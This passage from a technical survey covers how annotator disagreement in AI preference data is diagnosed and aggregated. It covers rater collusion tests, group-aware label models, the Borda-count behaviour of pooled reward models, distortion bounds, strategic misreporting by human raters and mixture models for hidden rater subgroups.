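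Clumsy collusion may still be detectable. If two people judge independently, their rate of agreement with each other can't exceed the average of their rates of agreement with their own earlier answers. If several raters match one another 95% of the time but repeat their own choices only 70% of the time, they are probably copying or coordinating. Saboteurs who each apply the same rule independently would pass this test.

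### Keeping one answer for each known group

Some datasets record a characteristic that may explain the disagreement, such as a rater's age or education. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses such characteristics to extend MACE, giving each item one correct answer per group instead of one for everyone. In the model, a rater either gives their own group's answer or spams, so their estimated competence can fall for contradicting their own group but not for contradicting another.

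Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in the other. Each of 500 items received five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related models kept recovering the majority's answers but recovered fewer of the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of each rater's competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

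Recovering a small group's answers takes many labels per item. In a simulation where the groups disagreed on 20% of items, five labels per item were enough to recover the answers of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy. For a 10% minority, even 15 labels per item weren't enough to reach that level. With five labels drawn at random, 59% of items have no label from a 10% minority, compared with 17% for a 30% minority. The 92% is also only about 12 points better than giving the minority the majority's answers, which would have been right about 80% of the time.

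When the simulated groups disagreed on very few items, NUTMEG overestimated how often they disagreed, so it mistook some spam for a difference of opinion. The simulated spammers also answered at random, unlike the real spammers who stand out most. The model depends on having the right groups, because dividing annotators by age can't preserve a disagreement unrelated to age.

### Three explanations for an even split

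Agreement tables combine evidence from many comparisons. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what a developer can learn about a single comparison without assuming any scores or groups. They imagine that a rater who sees responses A and B may prefer A, prefer B or have no preference. A rater's tendency $m$ is their probability of preferring A minus their probability of preferring B. It is 1 for someone who always prefers A and 0 for someone who leans neither way. Three quantities then describe the population:

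- The average preference, $\mu$, is the mean of $m$ across raters.
- The lasting disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of $m$ across raters. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendency and 1 if two equal camps always make opposite choices.
- The share with no preference, $\alpha$, is the average probability that a rater has no preference when asked.

In an ordinary preference dataset, raters have to choose. If someone without a preference picks a side by tossing a fair coin, the probability of a label for A is:

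$$P(A) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in the formula, so anonymous forced choices determine only the average preference. Even this assumes that people without a preference choose as if by a fair coin flip. If they lean toward one side by an unknown amount, the labels don't determine $\mu$ either.

Saravanan and colleagues also work out exactly which combinations are compatible with a given split:

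$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu| \quad \text{and} \quad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

If 60% of labels favor A, $\mu$ is 0.2. The share with no preference could be anything from 0 to 0.8, and the lasting disagreement anything from 0 to 0.96, though they can't both be at their maximum. A lopsided result is less ambiguous. If 95% of labels favor A, the share with no preference is at most 0.1 and the lasting disagreement at most 0.19.

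An even split is the most ambiguous result. Here are three populations that produce it, along with the results of two further measurements:

| Population | Labels for A | Two raters disagree | A rater reverses their choice when asked again | Raters choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a momentary preference that keeps changing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with fixed, opposite preferences | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
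| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues suggest a different response to each population: averaging out the noise in a population like the first, giving each of the two camps its own model, and asking for more information or abstaining when nobody has a preference. With only anonymous forced choices, any test to tell two of these populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however many labels are collected.

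### Asking the same rater twice

Asking the same questions again reveals lasting disagreement. If we code a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1, the product of two labels is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The probability that they differ is therefore (1 − average product) / 2.

Two different raters choose independently, so the average product of their labels is $\mu \times \mu$. When the same rater answers twice, both labels come from one tendency $m$. The average product is then the mean of $m^2$, which equals $\mu^2 + \tau$ by the definition of variance. This gives:

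$$D_{\text{between}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{within}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose different raters disagree 40% of the time and raters reverse their own choices 15% of the time. The gap is 0.25, so the lasting disagreement is 0.5.

We can also use the same two numbers to calculate how much of the variance in labels comes from differences between raters. A disagreement rate of 40% between raters implies that $\mu^2$ is 0.2, so about 72% of labels favor one response. The variance of the labels is $1 - \mu^2 = 0.8$, and differences between raters account for five-eighths of it. By the inequality above, the share with no preference is at most 0.3.

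If raters disagree with one another as often as they reverse their own choices, their inconsistency is enough to explain all the disagreement. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, people reversed 32% of their choices, so a 32% disagreement rate between raters on similar comparisons could be explained without any difference in taste.

Asking raters the same question again can't measure the share with no preference, because a person with no preference and one whose preference keeps changing will reverse their choices equally often. Letting raters abstain measures this share directly, and datasets that allow ties, such as MultiPref, already contain some of this information. Abstentions alone don't measure lasting disagreement, so separating it from changing preferences and from no preference requires both methods.

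The number of labels a developer needs depends on what they want to know. The identity holds for every comparison, so it also holds for averages over many of them. With 400 repeated judgments and 400 pairs of labels from different raters, the average lasting disagreement in the example would have a margin of error of about 0.12. That could be enough to show whether one subject produces more lasting disagreement than another.

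Diagnosing each comparison separately takes far more labels. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels per comparison, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 labels with abstention allowed. For the cases they simulated, their theorem requires about 9,000 repeats and 36,000 ordinary labels to guarantee a 95% chance of diagnosing a single comparison correctly. The simulations show that this guarantee is conservative, but MultiPref has only four labels per comparison.

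### When the repeat test misleads

The derivation assumes that a rater's second answer is a fresh judgment. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent. Suppose everyone's preference keeps changing, so both disagreement rates should be 50%. If raters remember and repeat half of their earlier answers, they reverse themselves only 25% of the time. The formula then gives a lasting disagreement of 0.5 when the true value is zero.

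A longer gap between the two questions reduces this problem, but people may learn or change their minds in the meantime, and the formula counts any such change as wavering. A developer could try several gaps and see whether the estimate settles. The developer should also randomize which side each response appears on every time, so that someone who always clicks left isn't mistaken for someone with a firm opinion.

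Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data built from the constructions in their proofs. The tests confirm the algebra and show how many labels the method needs when its assumptions hold. Whether real raters meet those assumptions closely enough is still unknown.

Lasting disagreement also isn't always a difference in values, as Saravanan and colleagues stress. When rating the same item twice, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive will do so both times. A rater who doesn't know that a medical answer contains a dangerous mistake will miss it both times, and a saboteur will favor the same company again. Repeats separate stable causes of disagreement from unstable ones, but they don't show whether a stable cause is an error or a difference in values.

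De Langis and colleagues suggest using raters' reading behavior to tell differing opinions from low confidence or poor work. In their data, disagreement was more common when raters followed long, looping paths through the text. A dissenter who reads both responses steadily and makes the same choice when asked again is more likely to have a real difference in preference than one who wanders between them. Steady reading and a repeated choice still wouldn't rule out a consistent misunderstanding.

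### Noise or information?

Researchers differ on whether to treat annotator disagreement as noise or information by default. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that this depends on the task. Disagreement is noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, which developers can usually fix. It is information when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Preference comparisons are hard to classify this way, because a single one may involve a factual error, a vague instruction and a matter of taste.

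There is evidence that the people who dissent most are often the least consistent, which gives some support to treating disagreement as noise. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which the anthropologist Boster led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc. The informants who agreed most with the group were also the most likely to repeat their own answers on a retest. Boster concluded that agreement reflects knowledge. A careful minority would not fit this pattern, because its members would contradict the group but still repeat their own answers. If annotators judged some comparisons more than once, a developer could look for such people directly.

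Another argument for the noise view is that errors tend to cancel out in averages. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref once with experts' labels and once with crowdworkers' labels, and the order was identical despite many disagreements about individual comparisons. But whether the order stays the same depends on how far apart the models are. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching from one set of raters to the other would have an 86% chance of changing the order. A reward model also learns from individual labels, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the two sets of labels are interchangeable for training.

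The best argument for treating disagreement as information is that some of it can be predicted from who the raters are. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, and tested how well they predicted the spread of labels from new raters in each demographic group. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's separate answers for each group worked better than training on a single answer per item or on everyone's raw labels, which suggests that the ratings contained both real group differences and noise worth removing. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Raters disagreed a great deal, but their demographic group explained little of the disagreement.

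Keeping random errors is also easier to correct than removing a minority. Collecting more labels will gradually average out random errors, but if a filter has removed a minority, more labels collected and filtered in the same way will reproduce the gap. This favors light filtering when comparisons are mostly about taste, and it fits the finding that filters did least harm when they removed under 5% of raters.

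The argument is weaker for stable errors, which don't average out either. If a third of raters consistently prefer a medical answer that contains a dangerous dose, every test described here could classify them as a coherent group with lasting preferences. Giving them a model that reflects those preferences would be a mistake, but recognizing this requires a pharmacist or some other source of evidence about the correct dose.

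## What is lost when all raters are pooled into one preference model?

Standard training fits one Bradley-Terry model to all the labels, without determining whether a dissenting rater is wrong or has different preferences. Fitting a single model still resolves the disagreement, in effect by a voting rule.

Suppose 100 raters judge three responses to the same prompt. Sixty of them rank A over B over C, and the other forty rank B over C over A. Everyone always chooses the response they rank higher. The table shows how often each response wins.

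| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the dataset only compares A with B, the pooled model gives A the higher score. If the dataset also includes comparisons with C, and all three pairs appear equally often, B gets the highest score. This happens even though C is nobody's favorite and no rater has changed their preference between A and B.

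### Why the pooled model follows the Borda count

The averages in the last column are Borda counts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count when every pair is equally likely to be compared.

The proof needs only the condition for the best fit. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of raters who prefer response $a$ to response $c$, and let $r_a$ be the score of $a$. With unlimited labels, the training loss is:

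$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq c} p(a,c)\,\log \sigma(r_a - r_c)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response $a$, this gives:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for $a$, and the right side adds up the actual ones, so the best fit matches each response's average win rate exactly. If we add one half to both sides, as if each response were also compared with itself and won half the time, the left side becomes $F(r_a)$, where $F(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r_c)$ runs over all the responses. $F$ is the same function for every response and increases with $t$, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

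Developers often penalize large scores, which adds an increasing term to the left side of each equation and leaves the order unchanged. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that these win-rate equations completely determine the penalized fit.

In the example, solving the equations gives scores of 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. With these scores, the model matches each response's average win rate, but it predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when B actually wins only 40%. No set of three scores could get every pair right, because B always beats C but A does no better against C than against B.

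### Strength of preference

Whether B or A should win depends on how strongly people prefer one to the other. Let each rater's utility for a response, meaning how much they value it, run from 0 to 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minority (40%) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.2 |

The sixty raters in the majority barely prefer A to B and gain 0.1 each if A is chosen, while the forty in the minority find A worthless and lose 1 each. When the dataset compares only A with B, the pooled model picks A, which lowers average utility by 0.34, more than a third of what was available.

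Including C helped B here, but only by luck. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with the opposite result. In it, 60% of raters value response $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0, while everyone values $b$ and $c$ between 1 and 3. Response $a$ has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. It still loses the Borda count to $b$, 60% to 65%, because $b$ beats $c$ so reliably.

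Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. A response that a rater ranks last therefore gets the same score from that rater whether they find it disastrous or only slightly worse than the rest. They give the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of these users would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which badly hurts the few who need them. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so they don't conclude that the strength of preferences should always count.

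### The result depends on which responses the developer compares

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO and to unequal sampling. A response's win rate against each opponent is then weighted by how often that opponent appears. In the running example, B wins if C makes up more than 20% of the responses drawn for comparison, and A wins if C makes up less. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because even unlimited labels would give the same result.

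To see how often sampling matters for real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much each group of respondents valued each answer. Changing how often the options were compared with one another could reorder the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and change the top option for 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough. The data are survey answers rather than judgments of chatbot responses, and the estimated values depend on a formula that converts an answer's popularity into its worth.

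When 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, the Borda count favored the third of four options, which was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The average of the estimated values favored "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues call the Borda count's tendency to favor middling options the promotion of mediocrity. They also give a hypothetical case in which one third of users love long summaries, one third love short ones and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium-length summaries have the lowest average value but narrowly win the Borda count.

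Near-duplicate responses can shift the result by accident. If a language model keeps producing almost the same answer, that answer takes up more of the comparisons. Suppose the sampled responses are four close variants of A, one B and one C. C's share falls to a sixth, and A wins. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In a case study with a single prompt and language models as raters, adding near-copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than their weighted one.

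### Why anonymous labels can't reveal the average

No other formula can recover average utility from the same labels. In the running example, the labels would be identical if the majority valued B at 0.1 instead of 0.9. B's average would then be 0.46, below A's 0.6, and A would be the right choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general for raters who always choose the response they value more.

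Raters who sometimes waver reveal a little more, since people usually waver more between responses they value almost equally. Shirali and colleagues show that this still isn't enough when the labels are anonymous. Take two populations that each choose A 60% of the time:

- Everyone chooses A 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, each rater's score gap is 0.41 in favor of A.
- 70% of raters choose A about 86% of the time, a gap of 1.8. The other 30% choose it once in 10,000 times, a gap of −9.2. The average gap is −1.5, in favor of B.

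In their general argument, they multiply everybody's scores by 100, then replace 99% of the people with others who are indifferent between all the responses. The average score of each response stays the same, but the labels look almost exactly like coin tosses. Any ranking by average score is therefore compatible with nearly random labels, so no method can guarantee finding the right ranking from a fixed number of labels.

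The average score is a debatable target. Shirali and colleagues defend it because labels reveal only the gaps between a rater's scores. Of the ways they consider to combine raters' scores, only weighted sums keep the ranking the same when all of one person's scores shift by the same amount, whereas such a shift can change the ranking if the goal is to maximize the worst-off group's score. But the scale of scores is ambiguous in the Boltzmann-rational model, so careless raters appear to have smaller gaps than careful raters who care just as much. Averaging the scores therefore gives careless raters less say.

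### What pairs of labels from the same rater add

Suppose half the raters choose A 92% of the time and the other half choose it 28% of the time. A wins 60% overall, so a pooled model infers a score gap of 0.41, while the true average gap across raters is 0.75. Pooling underestimates the gap because the logistic curve flattens out, so the first group's strong preferences add little to A's share of the vote. This is easier to correct when the dataset links labels to raters, even if it links only two labels per person.

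Shirali and colleagues correct for this with the variance of the gap across raters, $V$. If $\bar g$ is the average gap, then approximately:

$$P(\text{A}) \approx \sigma(\bar g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar g)\,V, \qquad V \approx \frac{P(\text{same rater picks A twice}) - P(\text{A})^2}{\sigma'(\bar g)^2}$$

The numerator of $V$ is the variance of the raters' probabilities of choosing A, which Saravanan and colleagues call lasting disagreement (up to a factor of four). In the example, a rater asked twice picks A both times 46% of the time, while two different raters both pick A 36% of the time. Solving the two equations together gives an average gap of 0.81, much closer to 0.75. The formula omits higher-order terms, so it is least reliable where raters differ most.

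A neural network can estimate the probability that a rater would pick A twice on the same comparison, even if nobody judges a comparison twice. Each rater labels two unrelated comparisons, and the network learns to predict both choices jointly from the text. Entering the same comparison as both inputs then gives the estimate. Datasets with rater identifiers, such as MultiPref, allow this. However, the network must extrapolate from pairs of different comparisons to pairs of identical ones, which is the method's weakness.

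In principle, having each person repeat the same comparison many times would reveal their utility gaps directly. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats it takes to rank AI models by average utility. Strong preferences are hard to measure because it takes hundreds of repeats to distinguish a rater who picks A 99% of the time from one who picks it 99.9% of the time, even though their gaps are 4.6 and 6.9.

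Shirali and colleagues also consider a richer dataset, in which one rater of every type labels each comparison. They found a training loss that recovers the average exactly, using only the comparisons on which all types agree. In the example, two raters, one from each half, would both choose A with probability 0.92 × 0.28 = 0.258 and both choose B with probability 0.08 × 0.72 = 0.058. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1.50, and dividing by the two types gives 0.75, the true average gap.

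This discards the 68% of comparisons on which the two raters disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every loss of this kind must also discard disagreements to find the right policy. That proof does not justify dropping contested comparisons from an ordinary dataset, as several developers do. Unanimous votes from a randomly drawn panel of anonymous raters reveal only the overall win rate.

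The alternative is to train a reward model for each type of rater, average the models' scores and relabel the data with the result. This discards no data, but it requires extra training and storage for every type, and the developer has to know the types.

### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that works with anonymous labels, called distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each response a distribution of scores. In one version this is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is:

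$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to ten fixed score levels. A wide distribution means that people or criteria disagree about the response, and a cautious developer can rank responses by a low percentile instead of the mean.

In the running example with all three responses, the best fit gives A a very wide distribution and gives B and C narrow ones. A has the highest mean, but B has the highest first percentile, so the cautious rule picks B. It would also pick B if the majority valued B at only 0.1, even though A would then have the higher average. The method detects that raters disagree but doesn't measure how much they lose when the other side's choice is picked. With only A and B, it can't detect the disagreement, because a 60% win rate fits any spread.

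The main test used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some labels favor the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a reward model and tested it on 187 pairs of answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer to a "jailbreak" prompt, which is written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Labels and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
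|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, bell curve, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten levels, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the two kinds of label produced a model that preferred the harmful answer in 47 of the 187 pairs, and the best cautious version reduced that to 25. The improvement came from the caution. When the two distributional models ranked answers by mean score alone, they preferred the harmful answer in 57 and 60 pairs, more than the ordinary pooled model did.

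The method also detected the conflict without being given any information about it. With the bell-curve version, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels and only 53% for the two combined.

But the researchers had to strengthen the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to study it. In the original data, harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels and ordinary ones with helpfulness labels, so a pooled model could predict from the prompt which standard applied. To change this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The test also concerns two criteria rather than two groups of people. A rule that avoids whatever people disagree about makes sense for dangerous instructions, but on politics or style it might favor bland answers.

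### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is highest. In the running example, picking A over B gives a ratio of 0.94/0.6, or about 1.57.

Their raters follow Bradley-Terry, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a common factor $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ means more decisive raters. At $\beta = 4.6$, a rater picks a worthless response over an ideal one 1% of the time. If each rater gives one label, no method whatsoever can guarantee a distortion below:

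$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

That is 2.34 at $\beta = 4.6$. The proof uses an example with one excellent response among many mediocre ones. Suppose 19% of raters value the excellent response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority picks it over another response 99% of the time and the majority does so 39% of the time. Across all raters, it therefore wins half its comparisons, as does every other response. Its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others, but the labels don't distinguish it from them.

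Gölz and colleagues show a weaker guarantee for pooled training: its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 5.5 at $\beta = 4.6$. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) tightened this bound to twice the expression, or 4.7, which nearly matches the known lower bound for very decisive raters.

Those figures assume that the trained model can give any response. In practice, a penalty keeps it close to a reference model, and the worst case then grows at least exponentially with $\beta$. The problem arises when most comparisons involve a response that the trained model can hardly ever give. The pooled model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the few between responses the trained model can give. If the developer chooses the two responses in a pair jointly rather than independently, the loss has no upper limit. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees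 for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes a sampling scheme that concentrates comparisons on responses the current model is likely to give, which should reduce such mismatches.

Nash learning looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. It achieves the best possible guarantee, 2.34 in this case, with or without the penalty. That guarantee covers the worst case, so Nash learning can still do worse than another method on a particular population. In the running example, it would choose A, which beats both rivals 60% of the time, and so deliver 0.6, while the Borda count delivers 0.94.

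The guarantee does not cover the example because its raters never waver. If they had the same utilities but a $\beta$ of 4.6, the majority, whose preference is weak, would pick A over B only 61% of the time, while the minority would pick B 99% of the time. A's share would drop to 37%, and both methods would choose B. These results therefore depend on wavering reflecting weak preference. If the forty minority raters were careless and the sixty majority raters careful, the same noise would hide the minority's strong preference.

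### Why raters gain by misreporting

In the three-response example, B ranks first when raters answer honestly. Suppose the sixty majority raters falsely claim to prefer C to B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B falls from 70% to 40% and C rises to 50%. A now ranks first, and C ranks above B even though every rater prefers B to C. Each majority rater gains 0.1 in utility, but average utility falls from 0.94 to 0.6.

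Just over a third of the majority would have been enough. The minority can't retaliate, because it already puts B first and A last.

Raters can change which option wins by exaggerating how strongly they prefer it, without misreporting which option they prefer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, for its model of pooled training, that a rater always gains by overstating the strength of their preferences, and gains more the more they overstate it. In a comparison of A with B at $\beta = 4.6$, honest majority raters choose A 61% of the time and B wins. If they choose A every time, A wins with 60% of the labels. These raters would look unusually reliable because they never contradict themselves or one another.

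In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that two methods designed for raters with diverse preferences still give raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. For one of the methods, they show that a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, such as a harmless turn of phrase.

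A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such rule can deliver as little as $1/k$ of the best average utility with $k$ raters. They rely on a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater serves the group badly when everyone else wants the opposite, and the two fixed options may both be worthless.

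Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. Suppose five raters put weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 on brevity. The mean and the median are both 1. If the last rater exaggerates and reports 30, the mean rises to 6.4 but the median stays at 1. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across the plausible medians.

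This is approximately strategyproof, and it approaches the best policy as the number of raters and labels grows. But it assumes that preferences are weighted sums of known features, that the model can adjust each feature independently, and that each rater has labeled enough varied comparisons. A median also ignores how strongly raters actually hold a preference. If four raters give a feature zero weight and the fifth gives it a weight of 10, the median is zero whether or not the fifth is honest.

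Payments offer another way to discourage misreporting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes auction-style rules for combining reward models. It also describes older "peer prediction" schemes, which pay people in ways that encourage honest answers when nobody can check them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Peer prediction seems better suited to contractors, who mostly want to be paid, than to people who care about the model's outputs.

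It is unclear how much honest raters exploit these incentives now. One contractor among hundreds has little influence over the final model and may not care about it. The incentive is stronger for users who rate a chatbot they rely on and for organized groups with a cause. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

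### When pooling is a reasonable choice

Siththaranjan and colleagues criticize pooling, but they prove that it ranks responses by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This condition roughly holds when raters' differences are idiosyncratic, but fails when a group strongly dislikes one particular response.

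Pooling also does little harm when the text shows which standard applies, as it did in the original HH-RLHF data. Raters can agree that a cooking question and a medical question call for different kinds of answer.

Pooling raters can cause only a modest average loss, even when their preferences conflict. Shirali and colleagues relabeled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A pooled reward model agreed with the average of the three types on 89.6% of test comparisons, and their unanimity method raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulation favored the unanimity method because it redrew the three types' labels on each comparison until they agreed, so it discarded no comparisons, whereas real raters would disagree on some.

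The strongest practical argument for pooling is that it needs less data. Suppose 70% of the labels come from a majority that prefers A 70% of the time, and 30% from a minority that prefers it 60% of the time. A developer who wants to estimate the minority's figure can pool all the labels, which gives an estimate 7 points too high on average, or use only the minority's labels, which gives an unbiased but noisier estimate. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error of each.

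| Labels in total | Pooled estimate | Minority's labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.4 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 7.2 points | 2.8 points |

With 100 labels, pooling gives even the minority a slightly better estimate, but with 1,000 it gives them a much worse one. If the two groups were only 4 points apart, pooling would still give the minority a better estimate at 500 labels. A reward model shares information between similar texts, so the relevant count is the number of labels that bear on a given kind of comparison, which may be small even in a large dataset.

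A developer may also need a single model regardless of the raters' preferences, because the developer often doesn't know which type of user a chatbot is talking to. Shirali and colleagues note that one shared policy may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

Average agreement can hide a loss to a small group of users. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of users slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find deeply offensive. Pooled training favors that response, and the result would score 90% on a test that counted how many users got the response they preferred.

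## How are hidden subgroups recovered, and does it help?

Learning separate preferences for each group of raters could avoid some of the losses from pooling, but the dataset doesn't record which group each rater belongs to. A mixture model estimates the groups and their preferences together, much as Dawid-Skene does with answers and competence.

### One score function per group

Suppose there are $K$ groups. Group $k$ makes up a share $h_k$ of the raters and has its own score function $r_k$. If rater $i$ chose response $w_{ij}$ over response $l_{ij}$ on prompt $x_{ij}$, the probability of all of that rater's labels is:

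$$P(\text{labels of rater } i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k \prod_j \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, w_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij}, l_{ij})\big)$$

The product covers everything one rater did, so the model assumes that a person stays in the same group throughout. EM fits it by alternating two steps:

1. For each rater and group, multiply the group's share by the probability it gives to the rater's labels. Divide by the total over all groups to get the membership probability $\gamma_{ik}$.
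2. Set each share $h_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over raters. Then refit each group's score function to all the labels, giving rater $i$'s labels a weight of $\gamma_{ik}$.

Suppose 70% of raters belong to one group and 30% to another. When a long answer meets a short one, the larger group picks the long one 80% of the time and the smaller group 20% of the time. If a rater picks the short answer in three out of four such comparisons, the probability of those choices is 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.0064 under the larger group and 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1024 under the smaller one. After weighting by the groups' shares, the rater has an 87% probability of belonging to the smaller group. In the next round, the rater's labels count 87% toward that group's scores and 13% toward the other's.

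### How many labels it takes to place a rater

Only contested comparisons, where the groups' preferences differ, help identify a rater's group. In the example, each choice typical of a group multiplies the odds that the rater belongs to it by four, and each untypical choice divides them by four. Raters make typical choices 80% of the time, so the logarithm of the odds grows by an average of (0.8 − 0.2) × ln 4 = 0.83 per contested label. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of 3.0, so reaching them takes about four contested labels. The table assumes two groups of equal size with known preferences.

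| How often the two groups choose the same response | Contested labels for 20-to-1 odds, on average | All labels, if a tenth are contested |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 1.7 | 17 |
| 80% and 20% | 3.6 | 36 |
| 70% and 30% | 8.8 | 88 |
| 60% and 40% | 37 | 369 |

The average MultiPref rater gave 184 labels, which would be enough for the first three rows. But some raters need more labels than others because their choices happen to resemble the other group's. If the two groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, it takes nine contested labels, or about 90 in all, before nine out of ten raters reach 20-to-1 odds for the right group. A rater from a group that makes up only 5% of the pool needs three or four extra contested labels to overcome the initial odds against them.

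Careless raters cause a different problem, because this model has no group for people without preferences. If a rater tosses a coin on 18 contested comparisons, the model has a 48% chance of assigning them to one of the two groups with odds of at least 20 to 1. Adding a third group that chooses at random would help, because it would explain this rater's labels better than either real group about three times in four.

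### What one label per rater can't reveal

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, asked what a developer could learn from unlimited raters who each give a single label. In their model, a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style. The weights differ between raters, and the developer wants to learn the distribution of these weights.

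Two-way choices don't determine that distribution. Suppose half the raters have certain weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If the first half picks a response with probability $\sigma(g)$, the second half picks it with probability $\sigma(-g) = 1 - \sigma(g)$. The average is 50% for every pair, however strong the preferences are, and a population with no preferences would produce the same data. Unevenly divided populations can be ambiguous too, because replacing equal numbers of exact opposites with indifferent raters leaves every win rate unchanged.

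Asking raters to pick a favorite among three responses can resolve this. For example, the responses might be short, medium and long, with each step up in length adding 2 to the score for half the raters and subtracting 2 for the other half.

| Population | Picks short | Picks medium | Picks long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody has a preference | 33% | 33% | 33% |

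Few people in either half pick the medium answer, so its low share reveals the split. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem from econometrics, by Fox and colleagues, which shows that such choices determine the whole distribution of weights under these conditions:

- Raters choose among at least three responses according to the extension of Bradley-Terry to several options, with scores that are weighted sums of the features.
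- The features of each response can take every combination of values in some region around zero.
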